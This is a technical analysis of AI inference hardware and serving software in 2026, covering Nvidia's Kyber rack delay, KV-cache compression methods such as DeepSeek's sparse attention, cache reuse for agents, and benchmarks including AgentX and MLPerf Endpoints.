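LPX also avoids two shortages. It needs no HBM, and ServeTheHome points out that Samsung makes the chips, so they don't use Nvidia's scarce capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its GPUs.

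By late August 2026, LPX was in full production, and the cloud company Nebius planned to have racks running alongside Vera Rubin later in the year. Huang has said he would fill about a quarter of a data centre for programming work with Groq chips and the rest with Vera Rubin. Even in his plan, most of the money goes on chips with HBM, which are still needed to store the long contexts.

### The Kyber delay

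Nvidia has also changed its roadmap for the size of the scale-up system. Its current rack design, Oberon, connects 72 chips with copper cables. The next design, Kyber, connects 144, which would take more than 20,000 cables. Nvidia wants to replace the cables with a midplane, a single rigid circuit board that the computing and switching units plug into from either side.

The board is very hard to make. James describes three 26-layer sections pressed into one 78-layer board of almost a square metre, with copper tracks no more than 25 micrometres apart. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis blamed these difficulties for Kyber's delay of more than 12 months, to 2028.

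As a stopgap, Nvidia planned to place two Oberon racks back to back and link them with copper, but it dropped the idea after large customers objected to running two cabinets as one machine. A third design links eight Oberon racks with optical connections, for a total of 576 chips. SemiAnalysis expects this design to be late or scarce too, and doesn't expect the optical switches to be fully ready for production before the Feynman generation.

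(The names add to the confusion. Nvidia used to count processor dies and now counts whole chips, so it renamed the Vera Rubin NVL144 rack NVL72 without changing the hardware. The "576 GPUs" in early descriptions of Kyber were dies, four in each of 144 chips. NVL576 now means the eight linked Oberon racks.)

Nvidia has reportedly scaled back Rubin Ultra as well. It announced the chip with four dies and 100 quadrillion operations per second, twice its inference figure for Vera Rubin. Long Yue cites SemiAnalysis as saying that only a two-die version remains, with about half the performance. That version would do arithmetic about as fast as Vera Rubin, so any improvement would have to come from the memory.

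Nvidia replied only, "Our roadmap is intact." James points out that this could refer to the original roadmap or to one that Nvidia had already revised. On 15 July, Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but didn't address the reports about Kyber, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*. Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, reported that suppliers in Taiwan said a delay was unlikely to change Nvidia's chip roadmap or its market position. That could hold even if the Kyber rack is late, since Nvidia can sell the same chips in Oberon racks.

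The joint announcement with Cerebras in December lists Vera Rubin NVL72 for 2027 and mentions neither Rubin Ultra nor Kyber. The omission is weak evidence of a delay, because prefill doesn't need the largest racks. SemiAnalysis' account is specific about the faulty part and the abandoned alternatives, while Nvidia has denied a delay without giving a date. It seems more likely than not that few customers will have Kyber racks before 2028.

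### What a year's delay does to model size

Nesov's limit of 442 trillion parameters for 2028 assumes Kyber racks arrive in 2027. If Kyber comes a year later, the best Nvidia system widely available in 2028 would be an Oberon rack with the smaller Rubin Ultra. It would have about 27 TB of HBM, because it would have half as many chips as Kyber and half as much memory per chip as Nesov assumed. Four such racks in a pipeline could hold about 110 trillion parameters, a quarter of his figure.

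The effect on later years depends on whether Feynman is late too. Feynman's largest system links eight Kyber racks, so it needs both the midplane and the optical connections to work. All figures in the table are in trillions of parameters.

| Year | Model the training budget supports | Nesov's hardware limit | Limit if only Kyber is late | Limit if Feynman is also a year late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
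| 2027 | 30 | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| 2028 | 240 | 442 | 110 | 110 |
| 2029 | 650 | 1,700 | 1,700 | 221 |
| 2030 | 790 | 2,900 | 2,900 | 1,700 |

So Nvidia's hardware would again be the limit in 2028, and perhaps in 2029. A laboratory could still serve the 240-trillion-parameter model on a pipeline of nine of the smaller racks, but at full bandwidth each user would get about 48 tokens per second instead of 80. At 30% of full bandwidth, the rate would fall to 14 tokens per second, which is too slow for most uses.

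It could also train a model with fewer total parameters. With 8 total parameters for each active one instead of 30, Nesov's 2028 model would have about 75 trillion in total, which fits even on Vera Rubin racks. By his figures, the lower ratio has the same effect as halving the training compute. He expects training compute to grow more than threefold between 2027 and 2028, so this is equivalent to losing about seven months of growth, and probably less when data is scarce. The delay cuts the limit on model size by three quarters but reduces capability by much less.

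It should matter even less for the price of long contexts. Two Oberon racks can read as many caches per dollar as one Kyber rack with the same chips, according to Pope's argument about scale-up systems. But customers do lose speed for each user and the ability to run the largest models.

They can also buy from another supplier. Long Yue quotes SemiAnalysis as saying the delay gives AMD's MI500X and Google's TPU 8i a chance to overtake Rubin Ultra in scale-up system size. Nesov's formula gives a limit of about 330 trillion parameters for one full group of 1,152 TPU 8i chips, enough for his 2028 model without any Kyber racks. Google's chips relay messages through one another instead of through a central switch, so communication could take up more of each pass than the formula allows for.

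## Software that shrinks, moves or reuses the cache

Model designers have shrunk the KV cache much faster than chipmakers have improved memory. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an open model that keeps 890 bytes in HBM for each token of context. Kimi K2.6 keeps about 40 times as much, and DeepSeek's first model kept 437 times as much. Smaller cache entries reduce both the amount of data stored and the amount read, while sparse attention alone reduces only the amount read.

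This section compares the methods for a model with Kimi K2.6's 61 layers and 64 heads, keys and values of 128 numbers each, and a context of one million tokens. Each number takes 8 bits unless stated otherwise.

### Smaller records

If every head kept its own keys and values, the cache would have this size:

> bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per key × bytes per number

With 64 key-value heads, the cache takes 1 MB per token, or 1 TB for a context of one million tokens. Many models let groups of heads share keys and values. With 8 key-value heads instead of 64, the cache shrinks to 125 GB.

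Multi-head latent attention, which Kimi K2.6 uses, goes further. Each layer stores a single list of 576 numbers per token, and all 64 heads work from it:

> bytes per token = layers × 576 × bytes per number

This gives a cache of 35 KB per token, or 35 GB for a million tokens, but decoding takes more arithmetic. For each earlier token, each head compares its query with all 576 numbers and then adds up 512 of them, which takes 2,176 operations, compared with 512 for ordinary attention with keys and values of 128 numbers. At a million tokens, attention needs 8.5 trillion operations per output token instead of 2 trillion.

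On a GB200 rack at peak speed, those operations take 24 microseconds, while reading the 35 GB takes 61 microseconds. The extra arithmetic adds no time as long as the chips do both at once. But a method that shrinks the record without reducing the number of attention operations can speed up decode by at most 2.6 times before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. With Epoch AI's correction factors for real systems, the limit is 5.6 times.

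Storing the cache at lower precision also shrinks it. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, a survey from the computer maker Dell, concludes that 8-bit caches cause no loss of quality and that 4-bit caches cause almost none if the software treats unusually large values separately. At 2 bits, plain rounding makes a model's text predictions clearly worse, but the reported losses are small with a more careful method called KIVI. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores its long-range cache at 4 bits, with one 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers. The same format would shrink the example cache from 35 GB to 20 GB.

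The gain in speed depends on how many requests the chip processes together. Singh calculates that a 2-bit cache makes Llama 3 70B 1.25 times faster with one request of 128,000 tokens and 4.8 times faster with 32. The gain is smaller with one request because the chip spends most of its time reading weights. Singh assumes perfect software, but existing 4-bit methods lose time unpacking the compressed numbers on the chip's general-purpose circuits. QServe, which presents a serving system designed to avoid this delay, reports that unpacking added 20% to 90% to the running time of those methods.

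### Layers that forget

Some layers can do without the full history. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, half the layers attend only to a fixed window of recent tokens. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5, 45 of 60 layers keep a state of constant size that they update with each token, according to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026). For a model with windows, the cache has this size:

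> total bytes = bytes per token and layer × (full layers × context length + short layers × window length)

If 46 of the example's 61 layers kept only the last 128 tokens, the cache would shrink from 35 GB to 8.6 GB, and attention's arithmetic would fall by the same proportion. Only the other 15 layers could attend to older tokens. Zhao and colleagues warn that limiting attention to recent tokens weakens reasoning over long contexts.

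Other methods delete cached tokens that look unimportant. H2O, which keeps half the tokens, and SnapKV, which keeps a quarter, report retaining 96% to 99% of the original scores on general tests. But the system can't recover a token it has deleted. Singh points out that accuracy can collapse when a question concerns a deleted passage, and advises against deleting any tokens where users need exact retrieval.

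### Reading only part of the record

DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps everything but reads selectively. Each layer has a small "indexer", which stores a short index key for every token alongside the normal record. When the model produces a new token, the indexer scores all the earlier ones:

> index score = sum over index heads of: head weight × the larger of 0 and (index query · index key)

The layer then runs attention on the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. DeepSeek first trained the indexer to match the model's full attention for 2.1 billion tokens, then trained the whole model with selection switched on for another 944 billion, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

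With index keys of 128 numbers, the example's cache would grow from 35 GB to 43 GB. Reading would fall from 35 GB to 7.9 GB per output token, nearly all of it index keys. The model attends to only one token in 500, but it reads only 4.5 times less because the indexer still scans the entire context. Pope says the cost of some of DeepSeek's designs grows with the square root of the context length, but the scan in V3.2 grows in direct proportion to it.

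DeepSeek's next design, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also reduces storage. In half its layers, every four tokens share one entry, and an indexer selects 1,024 entries to read. In the other half, every 128 tokens share an entry, and the model reads every entry. All layers also keep the last 128 tokens uncompressed. An entry takes 576 bytes and an index key about 68, so a token needs about (576 + 68) ÷ 4 = 161 bytes in a layer of the first type and 576 ÷ 128 = 4.5 bytes in a layer of the second. Across 61 layers, the total is about 5 KB per token.

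That agrees with the figures in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). At a million tokens of context, the model needs 10% of V3.2's cache and 27% of its arithmetic per output token. Its cache is about 2% the size of a 16-bit cache with eight shared heads. DeepSeek calculated these savings from the model's design rather than by timing a running system.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also shares cache entries between layers. In the first half of the network, three layers each store one entry for every two tokens. In the second half, a single layer stores one entry per token. Nearly all the other layers reuse these entries, so the model stores only 2.5 per token. At 4 bits per number, each entry takes 288 bytes and its index key takes 68, for a total of 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes per token.

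The table applies each method to a context of a million tokens. The last column gives only the cost of reading the cache, assuming a GB200 rack at $4.00 per chip-hour and 30% of peak bandwidth.

| Method | Stored | Read per output token | Read cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for 64 heads | 1,000 GB | 1,000 GB | $463 |
| 8 shared key-value heads | 125 GB | 125 GB | $58 |
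| Latent attention (Kimi K2.6) | 35 GB | 35 GB | $16 |
| The same at 4 bits | 20 GB | 20 GB | $9 |
| Latent attention, 46 of 61 layers with short windows | 8.6 GB | 8.6 GB | $4 |
| Latent attention with V3.2's indexer | 43 GB | 7.9 GB | $3.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 GB | 0.7 GB | $0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (40 layers) | 0.9 GB | 0.2 GB | $0.08 |

### What this does to Pope's argument

DeepSeek-V4-Pro reads about 650 bytes for each token of context, close to the 800 bytes that Pope's method, once corrected, gives for Gemini. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, and current chips run its multiplications at 8-bit speed. On a GB200 rack, reading its cache would start to take longer than the arithmetic on its weights at about 200,000 tokens, or above 300,000 if the arithmetic includes attention. For Kimi K2.6, the crossover is at about 2,300 tokens. Nobody outside Google knows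 whether Gemini has a similar design, but a large model could clearly have the crossover that Pope inferred.

The effect is larger still for the 100-million-token context, Patel's month of work. Compared with Kimi K2.6's cache, V4.1-Flash's would shrink a session from 3.5 TB to 89 GB and cut the cost per million output tokens, at 30% of bandwidth, from about $1,700 to about $8. Processing the input once would occupy the rack for less than three minutes instead of 12 hours. Pope saw no good path around the memory limit, but on cost alone, the smaller cache looks like one.

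V4.1-Flash may not work at 100 million tokens. It accepts at most a million, and each layer attends to 512 selected entries. At the longer length, the indexer would have to find the right 512 among 50 or 100 million.

### How much accuracy is lost

The cleanest evidence comes from V3.2, because DeepSeek changed only the attention of an existing model and gave both versions the same final training. DeepSeek found no substantial loss of performance on short or long tasks. On AA-LCR, an outside test of reasoning over long documents, the version with sparse attention scored four points higher than the original. But the original's context length was 128,000 tokens, so the comparison doesn't cover contexts of a million tokens.

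The results for the later models are harder to interpret. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests at a million tokens, and that V4.1-Flash is better overall than V4-Flash despite its smaller cache. But V4.1-Flash also has about twice as many parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion. Those improvements could easily hide a loss from the compression. DeepSeek separately reports that 4-bit storage caused only marginal losses.

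Accuracy can also fall suddenly as compression increases, so a design that works well at one setting may be unusable at a stronger one. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) tests versions of V3.2 in which, it appears, only some layers keep their own indexer and the rest reuse its selections. When one layer in eight kept its indexer, scores on three long-context tests changed by less than a point, within the margin of error. With one in 32, the score on LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long documents, fell by 30 points, though extra training to imitate the original model reduced that loss to 5 points. A general benchmark may not reveal the problem. On the older LongBench, the same cut in indexers lowered the score by less than 3 points.

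### Keep, move or recompute

The system doesn't use the cache between two requests, so the operator can leave it in HBM, move it to cheaper memory, or delete it and repeat the prefill later. In the lecture, Pope splits the cost of each option into the cost of holding the cache and the cost of getting it back.

| Option | Cost of holding | Cost of getting it back |
|---|---|---|
| Leave in HBM | Share of HBM × chip rent × time | None |
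| Move to ordinary memory or flash | Share of that memory × its cost × time | Use of the slower memory during the transfer |
| Delete | None | Prefill time × chip rent |

Comparing the first and last options gives the time after which deleting is cheaper than keeping the cache in HBM. The rent cancels out:

> break-even time = prefill time × HBM capacity ÷ cache size

For Kimi K2.6 with a million tokens on a GB200 rack, prefill takes 4.4 seconds and the cache takes up 35 GB of the rack's 13.4 TB. The break-even time is 4.4 × 13,400 ÷ 35, or about 28 minutes. At 128,000 tokens, it is a little over 4 minutes. Pope leaves attention's arithmetic out of the prefill, which would make the break-even time 52 seconds at every length. An operator who used that figure for a long context would delete caches far too early.

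The break-even time is shorter for an older model with a larger cache. Singh calculates that one B200 chip needs 25 seconds to rebuild Llama 3 70B's cache for 128,000 tokens. The cache takes up 42 GB of the chip's 192 GB, so the break-even time is about two minutes. If the user comes back after ten minutes, holding the cache in HBM has used the equivalent of 131 seconds of the whole chip, five times as much as rebuilding it would. Fetching the cache from ordinary memory over a standard PCIe link takes 0.66 seconds, so for a ten-minute gap, moving it there is much better than keeping it in HBM or deleting it.

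### Choosing a slower memory

To choose among the slower memories, Pope uses the "drain time", the time it takes to read a memory's full contents once:

> drain time = capacity ÷ bandwidth

If the average cache is needed again after about this long, the system fully uses both the memory's capacity and its bandwidth. If caches are needed sooner, transfers become the bottleneck, and if they are needed later, the memory fills up while its bandwidth goes unused. Reading all of HBM takes about 20 milliseconds. Pope guesses 1 to 10 seconds for ordinary memory, a minute for flash and an hour for spinning disks.

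Nvidia's newest hardware fits his guess for ordinary memory. The Vera processor that accompanies the Rubin chips has 1.5 TB of it with 1.2 TB/s of bandwidth, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data* (2026), so reading all of it takes 1.25 seconds. A Vera Rubin rack has 36 of these processors, giving it 54 TB of ordinary memory, more than twice its HBM capacity.

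Pope also applies the idea to a price list that offers to store a cache for either five minutes or an hour. He concludes that the provider probably uses flash for the first and, to his surprise, spinning disks for the second. DeepSeek's practice makes this doubtful, because it keeps V4.1-Flash's caches on flash or in ordinary memory for at least 72 hours, more than 4,000 times the drain time Pope gives for flash. If storage is cheap enough, leaving some bandwidth unused costs less than repeating the prefill on expensive chips. The storage time on a price list is therefore weak evidence of where the cache is kept.

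DeepSeek's models store a window of recent tokens, uncompressed, in every layer. In V4, these windows took up nearly half of the long-term storage, although users rarely need them after a few minutes. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek keeps them only in ordinary memory, and only for minutes. If they are gone when a user returns, rebuilding them exactly would require processing 128 tokens of history for each layer, thousands in total. DeepSeek processes only the last 128 tokens instead, which gives a slightly wrong result but, it says, has a negligible effect on answers. Moving the windows out of long-term storage, together with the smaller long-range cache, cuts that storage to an eighth of V4-Flash's.

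### Hardware and serving software

Nvidia now sells a storage tier for this purpose, called CMX (formerly ICMS). It is a pool of flash that the racks in a group share over Ethernet, so a session can continue on any of their machines. A dedicated processor called BlueField-4 manages the pool. NAND Research's *NVIDIA STX & CMX* places CMX between the storage inside each machine and a company's general storage network. Nvidia describes it as a place for short-lived caches, which don't need the protections of permanent files.

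Nvidia claims that CMX yields up to five times as many tokens per second as traditional storage. Solidigm's *Understanding CMX (Context Memory eXtension) in Data Storage for AI* notes that Nvidia hasn't published the workload or the system it compared CMX with. Solidigm makes flash drives and would gain from CMX's success, which makes its caution more credible. In March 2026, Nvidia expected storage companies to offer products based on the design in the second half of the year.

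Older serving software reserved memory for the longest answer a request might need, and 60% to 80% of the cache space went to waste. PagedAttention allocates memory in small blocks, typically of 16 tokens, as the text grows, and wastes less than 4%. RadixAttention arranges stored caches in a tree so the system can quickly find the longest beginning that a new request shares with an old one. LMCache moves caches between chips, ordinary memory and disk. These methods don't have to change the model's answers.

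Software also has to reserve cache space according to the type of attention a model uses. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* calculates that a group of eight H100 chips can serve 104 DeepSeek-V3 requests at once, but only 15 if the system reserves space as though each head had its own keys and values. V4's mixture of records is even more complicated, but vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, supports it.

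### Why agents gain most

A stored cache doesn't help a user who submits a report and asks one question, but it can save an agent almost the whole prefill at each step, because the agent keeps resending nearly the same context.

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 10,000 tokens, so the context grows to a million. Without reuse, the system processes 10,000 tokens at the first step, 20,000 at the second and so on, about 50 million in total. With reuse, it processes each token once, or a million in all. For Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack, reuse cuts the prefill time from 151 seconds to 4.4 and the cost from $12 to 35 cents. The gaps between steps often last only as long as a test run or a file search, which is well within the break-even time, so it can make sense to keep the cache even in HBM.

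Several agents can also share a cache if their contexts start the same way. In Singh's example, eight requests start with the same 96,000 tokens, and each adds 32,000 of its own. Storing the common part once cuts the total cache by almost two-thirds. If that part is already cached when a request arrives, the wait for the first token falls from 25 seconds to about 9.

Reuse normally requires a new prompt to begin with exactly the same tokens as the cached one, because each key and value depends on all the tokens before it. If an agent's software changes a date in the opening instructions or shortens old tool results, the system has to reprocess everything after the change. CacheBlend can combine caches from separately processed documents by recomputing a small share of the tokens, but the result only approximately matches that of full recomputation. How often real agents get a cache hit depends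 on such details, and recorded sessions are a better guide to it than calculations.

### What remains after a cache hit

Sending Kimi K2.6's 35 GB cache over a 400-gigabit link takes 0.7 seconds, which is acceptable once per step but not once per token. A PCIe link has 1/125 of a B200's memory bandwidth, so a model that reads its whole cache for every token must keep that cache in HBM during decode. Slower memory can hold the caches of waiting sessions, but it adds no room for sessions that are generating tokens.

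Sparse attention could loosen this restriction. In the example with V3.2's indexer, only the 7.8 GB of index keys would have to stay in HBM, and each output token would need about 70 MB of selected records from elsewhere. Transferring them over one PCIe link would take around a millisecond, plus a delay in every layer, because the transfer can't start until that layer's indexer has chosen the records. DeepSeek doesn't do this with V4.1-Flash, which keeps its long-range cache in HBM while a session is running.

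A cache hit also saves only the cost of prefill. With Kimi K2.6 at a million tokens, that is 35 cents of arithmetic per agent step. If the agent then writes 2,000 tokens, reading the cache costs about 3 cents, so reuse has removed most of the bill. If it writes 100,000 tokens, reading the cache costs about $1.70, which only a smaller cache, sparser reading or accepted guesses from speculative decoding can reduce.

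## What benchmarks show about long agent sessions

Cache reuse largely determines the cost of a long agent session, and benchmarks can now measure that reuse by replaying recorded sessions. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis released AgentX, which replays 393 sessions of its staff using Claude Code. The median request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, *AgentX*, 2026). Almost all the input repeats the previous request, so a well-run system serves more than 95% of it from cache.

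With Epoch AI's correction factors, Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack would need about 105 ms to process such an input from scratch and 13 ms to read its cache while writing the answer. If 95% of the input is already cached, processing it takes only 9 ms. The whole request then takes 22 ms of the rack's time instead of 118 ms, so it costs about a fifth as much. Reading the cache takes up more than half of those 22 ms, even though the model takes in 300 times more text than it writes.

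These requests are much longer than the 25,000 tokens that Epoch AI assumes for agentic coding. With that assumption, the earlier estimate of Gemini's cache from Google's output price was 18 to 38 KB per token. At 142,000 tokens, the same calculation gives 3 to 7 KB, far less than Kimi K2.6's 35 KB. But the staff of a firm that studies AI hardware may use agents more heavily than most of Google's customers do.

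### How AgentX replays a session

SemiAnalysis recorded the traffic between its employees and the companies whose models they used. It collected more than 8,000 sessions, which had cost over $3 million, and published a selection with all the text replaced by codes. Each code stands for a block of 64 tokens, and two codes match only if the blocks and everything before them are the same. During the test, software fills the blocks with made-up programming text. The system being tested therefore receives meaningless content with roughly the same lengths, pauses and repetitions as the recorded sessions.

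The gaps between requests, usually the time a tool takes to run, have a median of 3.84 seconds, and only about a tenth exceed a minute. In 44% of the sessions, the main agent starts subagents, which work on part of the task with their own context. Subagents bring bursts of new input, which can push the main agent's cache out of memory. Each test lasts an hour and starts partway through the sessions, so that some context is already in the cache. The longest requests have 990,000 tokens.

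On a server with eight B300 chips, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had room for about 43 million tokens of cache, compared with 22 million on eight B200 chips. The B300 has only 50% more HBM, but the weights take up about 800 GB on either server, so the space left for caches roughly doubles. With 384 sessions running, the B300 server had 91% of the input cached in HBM. The B200 server, with 196 sessions, had 73% in HBM and nearly 20% in ordinary memory.

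V4-Pro's design implies 5 KB of cache per token, so the B300 server should hold well over 200 million tokens. Software probably explains much of the gap, since V4's mixture of records is hard to store efficiently. One change to LMCache, which moves caches between memories, cut its storage per token almost 20-fold by saving only the useful parts.

Many throughput figures from AgentX count input tokens as well as output. vLLM's developers (2026) report up to 130,000 tokens per second for each GPU on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In the median request of those runs, output made up about 0.5% of the tokens, so each GPU was generating perhaps 600 output tokens per second. Most of the input came from the cache.

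### Two other agent benchmarks

| Test | Sessions | Context length (tokens) | Main measure | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentX | Recorded Claude Code sessions | Median 142,000, at most 990,000 | Output per dollar or megawatt at each speed | SemiAnalysis, using a replay program from Nvidia |
| AA-AgentPerf | Agents fixing problems in public code | Mean 27,000, at most 131,000 | Agents per megawatt at three speeds | Artificial Analysis, a testing firm |
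| MLPerf Endpoints 1.0 | Coding and business tasks | Median 30,000 at the start, 200,000 by the 300th response | Full curves of speed against load | MLCommons, an industry consortium |

AA-AgentPerf, from June 2026, sets a required quality of service and then adds agents until the system can no longer meet it. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the three service levels are 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second, with limits of 10, 5 and 3 seconds on the wait for the first token. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) explains that the test sessions stay private so vendors can't tune their systems to them.

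At 20 tokens per second, Nvidia's GB300 rack served 91,507 agents per megawatt, about 20 times as many as the H200, according to Forkast. That is 11 watts per agent, counting only the power for the chips and their HBM. The 20-fold ratio implies roughly 4,600 agents per megawatt for the H200. AMD's MI355X served only 3,551, although it is newer than the H200 and has twice the memory. Nvidia tuned the GB300 configuration, while Artificial Analysis set up the AMD and H200 systems. The MI355X's shortfall against the H200 probably reflects the software more than AMD's chip.

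MLPerf Endpoints lets companies submit results at any time, and MLCommons has them peer-reviewed. The benchmark also checks the model's tool calls against reference answers, so a system can't gain speed by producing nonsense. The November 2026 version was the first to include the agent tasks in the table, and an earlier round in July used DeepSeek-R1.

### Epoch AI's index

All three tests need a working system and someone to tune it. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, instead models a chip's expected performance. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li adds memory and communication between chips to the usual measure, FLOP/s. The index applies the same agentic workload to every chip and expresses the result as a multiple of the GB300's capacity.

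Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports capacity scores of 1 for the GB300, about 0.53 for the B300 in an eight-chip server and 0.04 for the H100. The GB300 thus has about 25 times the capacity of the H100, although it does only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. It has 1.9 times the capacity of the B300, although both contain the same silicon.

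Much of the 25-fold difference probably comes from how much memory is left after loading the weights. If eight H100s hold Kimi K2.6, whose weights take 500 GB, each chip has about 17 GB left for caches. In a GB300 rack, each chip has 280 GB left, or 16 times as much. Comparing the chips by FLOP/s or bandwidth misses this difference, as the GB300's bandwidth is only 2.4 times higher.

In AgentX, eight-chip servers ran MiniMax M3, an open model with 432 billion parameters, at a lower cost than Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Quilici and colleagues explain that the software assigning requests to chips can become the bottleneck, and that nobody has tuned the methods that would use the whole rack well. A model this small also has less need for a rack. Larger systems make more sense for models like Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter successor to K2.6 that doesn't fit on a single B200 server.

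### Nvidia's claim of 30 times

On the day SemiAnalysis released AgentX, Nvidia announced that Vera Rubin delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300, at up to 35 times lower cost per token. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) describes this as 30 times more agentic work for the same energy. According to Nvidia's technical account, the 30-fold figure applies to DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 160 tokens per second per user. Nvidia ran the tests itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed them.

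The company attributes the gain to the software as well as the chip. It runs prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, spreads experts across the rack, sends each request to a chip that already holds its cache, and merges many small computations into one. It also uses 4-bit weights. GB300 can use most of these methods too, so the size of the gain depends on how well Nvidia tuned each system.

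Nvidia's two headline figures, up to 30 times the output per megawatt and up to 35 times lower cost, are hard to reconcile. By Nesov's figures, a Rubin rack draws 1.6 times as much power as a GB200 rack and costs 1.9 times as much per hour. A 30-fold gain per megawatt would then mean 48 times the output per chip and about 25 times lower cost. Nvidia may assume a smaller difference in price, or its two figures may apply to different speeds.

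Nvidia's claims for the previous generation vary just as widely.

| Comparison | Test and model | Tokens per second for each user | Gain per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 over H200 | Fixed-length requests, DeepSeek-R1 | not given | up to 40× |
| GB300 over H200 | AgentX, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | not given | up to 15× |
| GB300 over H200 | AgentX, Kimi K3 | not given | up to 80× |
| GB300 over H200 | AA-AgentPerf, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | about 20× |
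| Vera Rubin over GB300 | AgentX, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 160 | up to 30× |
| Vera Rubin over GB300 | MLPerf Endpoints, Kimi K3 | 50 | about 11× |

The 80-fold gain on Kimi K3 is a poor measure of the hardware, because the model's 1.4 TB of 4-bit weights don't fit on eight H200s and the H200 lacks software tuned for the model. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* concludes that a gap between chip generations is partly a gap in "engineering attention". On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by contrast, the H200 competes with the B200 on cost when few sessions run at once. Multiplying the "up to" figures from one generation to the next would therefore give a meaningless total.

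### How the required speed changes the ratio

MLPerf Endpoints shows what lies behind such ratios. The speeds below are total output divided by the number of sessions.

| System | Sessions at once | Output tokens per second | Per session | Wait for first token (slowest 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin | 5 | 804 | 161 | over 0.2 s |
| Vera Rubin, 32 chips | 1,024 | 41,414 | 40 | over 4.7 s |
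| Vera Rubin | 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | over 9.2 s |
| GB300, 48 chips | 48 | 2,210 | 46 | over 2.3 s |

The figures for 1,024 and 48 sessions come from Nvidia (2026) and are for Kimi K3. The other two rows come from Nexithon, which doesn't name the model, but they appear to belong to the same curve. MLPerf calculates speed per user differently, and its figures are 50 tokens per second for Vera Rubin at 1,024 sessions and 56 for GB300.

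Nvidia compares those two points and finds that Vera Rubin has more than 10 times the throughput per kilowatt. Per chip, the difference is 28-fold, because the test counts 3.2 kW for each Rubin chip and 1.25 kW for each GB300. None of the chip's main specifications improved by more than a factor of 3.5, and the GB300 system was serving one session per chip while Vera Rubin was serving 32. Most of the difference must therefore come from the choice of operating point, the software and the links between chips.

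The Vera Rubin curve shows how requiring a minimum speed for each session can widen the gap between two systems. Suppose another system produced half as many tokens per second at every load. If each session needs 20 tokens per second, the slower system can serve 1,024 sessions and produce 20,700 tokens per second in total. Vera Rubin can produce 48,900 or more, which is at least about 2.4 times as many.

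At 80 tokens per second per session, the slower system can serve only five sessions and produces about 400 tokens per second in total. Vera Rubin could serve around 70 sessions and produce 5,800, if speed changes smoothly between the measured points. The ratio is now 14. At 100 tokens per second per session, the slower system couldn't serve even five sessions, and the ratio would be larger still.

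A roughly twofold advantage for Vera Rubin over GB300 is realistic. In September's round of MLPerf Inference, a 72-chip Vera Rubin system was 95% faster than GB300, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). This is the closest there is to an independent check on Nvidia's claim, but MLPerf Inference is an older test built around separate requests, not long agent sessions. MLCommons has verified the GB300 result in MLPerf Endpoints, but the Vera Rubin result was still provisional when Nvidia published it.

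The 30-fold gain may well be real at 160 tokens per second. AA-AgentPerf's fastest level is 180 tokens per second, based on speeds that providers already sell, so some customers want service this fast. But an operator who needs to deliver only 20 or 30 tokens per second should expect a much smaller gain. The ratio at those lower speeds is a better guide to the cost of long contexts in general.

### How much software changes the results

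In the first months of AgentX, engineers from several companies, guided by the benchmark, submitted more than 70 improvements to serving software. In one of the larger ones, a fix to AMD's ATOM software raised the share of input reused from the cache from 5.6% to 96%. The software had been finding most of the stored text but rejecting it because the accompanying short window of recent tokens was missing.

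Another fix corrected an error that a test of speed alone would not have detected. When a system moved a shared cache of 127,500 tokens between groups of chips with different layouts, the data ended up in the wrong places. The model found 2 of 128 planted facts before the fix and all 128 afterwards.

Other changes shorten one delay but lengthen another. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one setting in the SGLang serving software raised output by 141% and removed most of the long pauses between tokens, but it also raised the median wait for the first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds, which is far too long for someone waiting at a screen.

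Better software can also raise performance as much as a new generation of hardware. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's optimisation system tripled vLLM's peak throughput for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on B200 chips, beating every comparable GB300 result published by then. The company sells the optimiser and ran the tests, but the result is plausible given how quickly the open software has improved.

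The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius tested the value of keeping more caches by adding a shared pool of flash to eight B300s running DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 512 agents. Nexithon reports that output was 3.7 times as high as with HBM alone, and that the share of successful requests producing a first token within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%. Without the flash, 60% of prefill was of text the system had already processed. The comparison overstates the benefit of flash for the many operators who already keep spare caches in ordinary memory. In one AgentX test of DeepSeek-V4, keeping caches in ordinary memory was enough to raise output by 82% over repeating the prefill.

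### Where AMD, Amazon and Google compete

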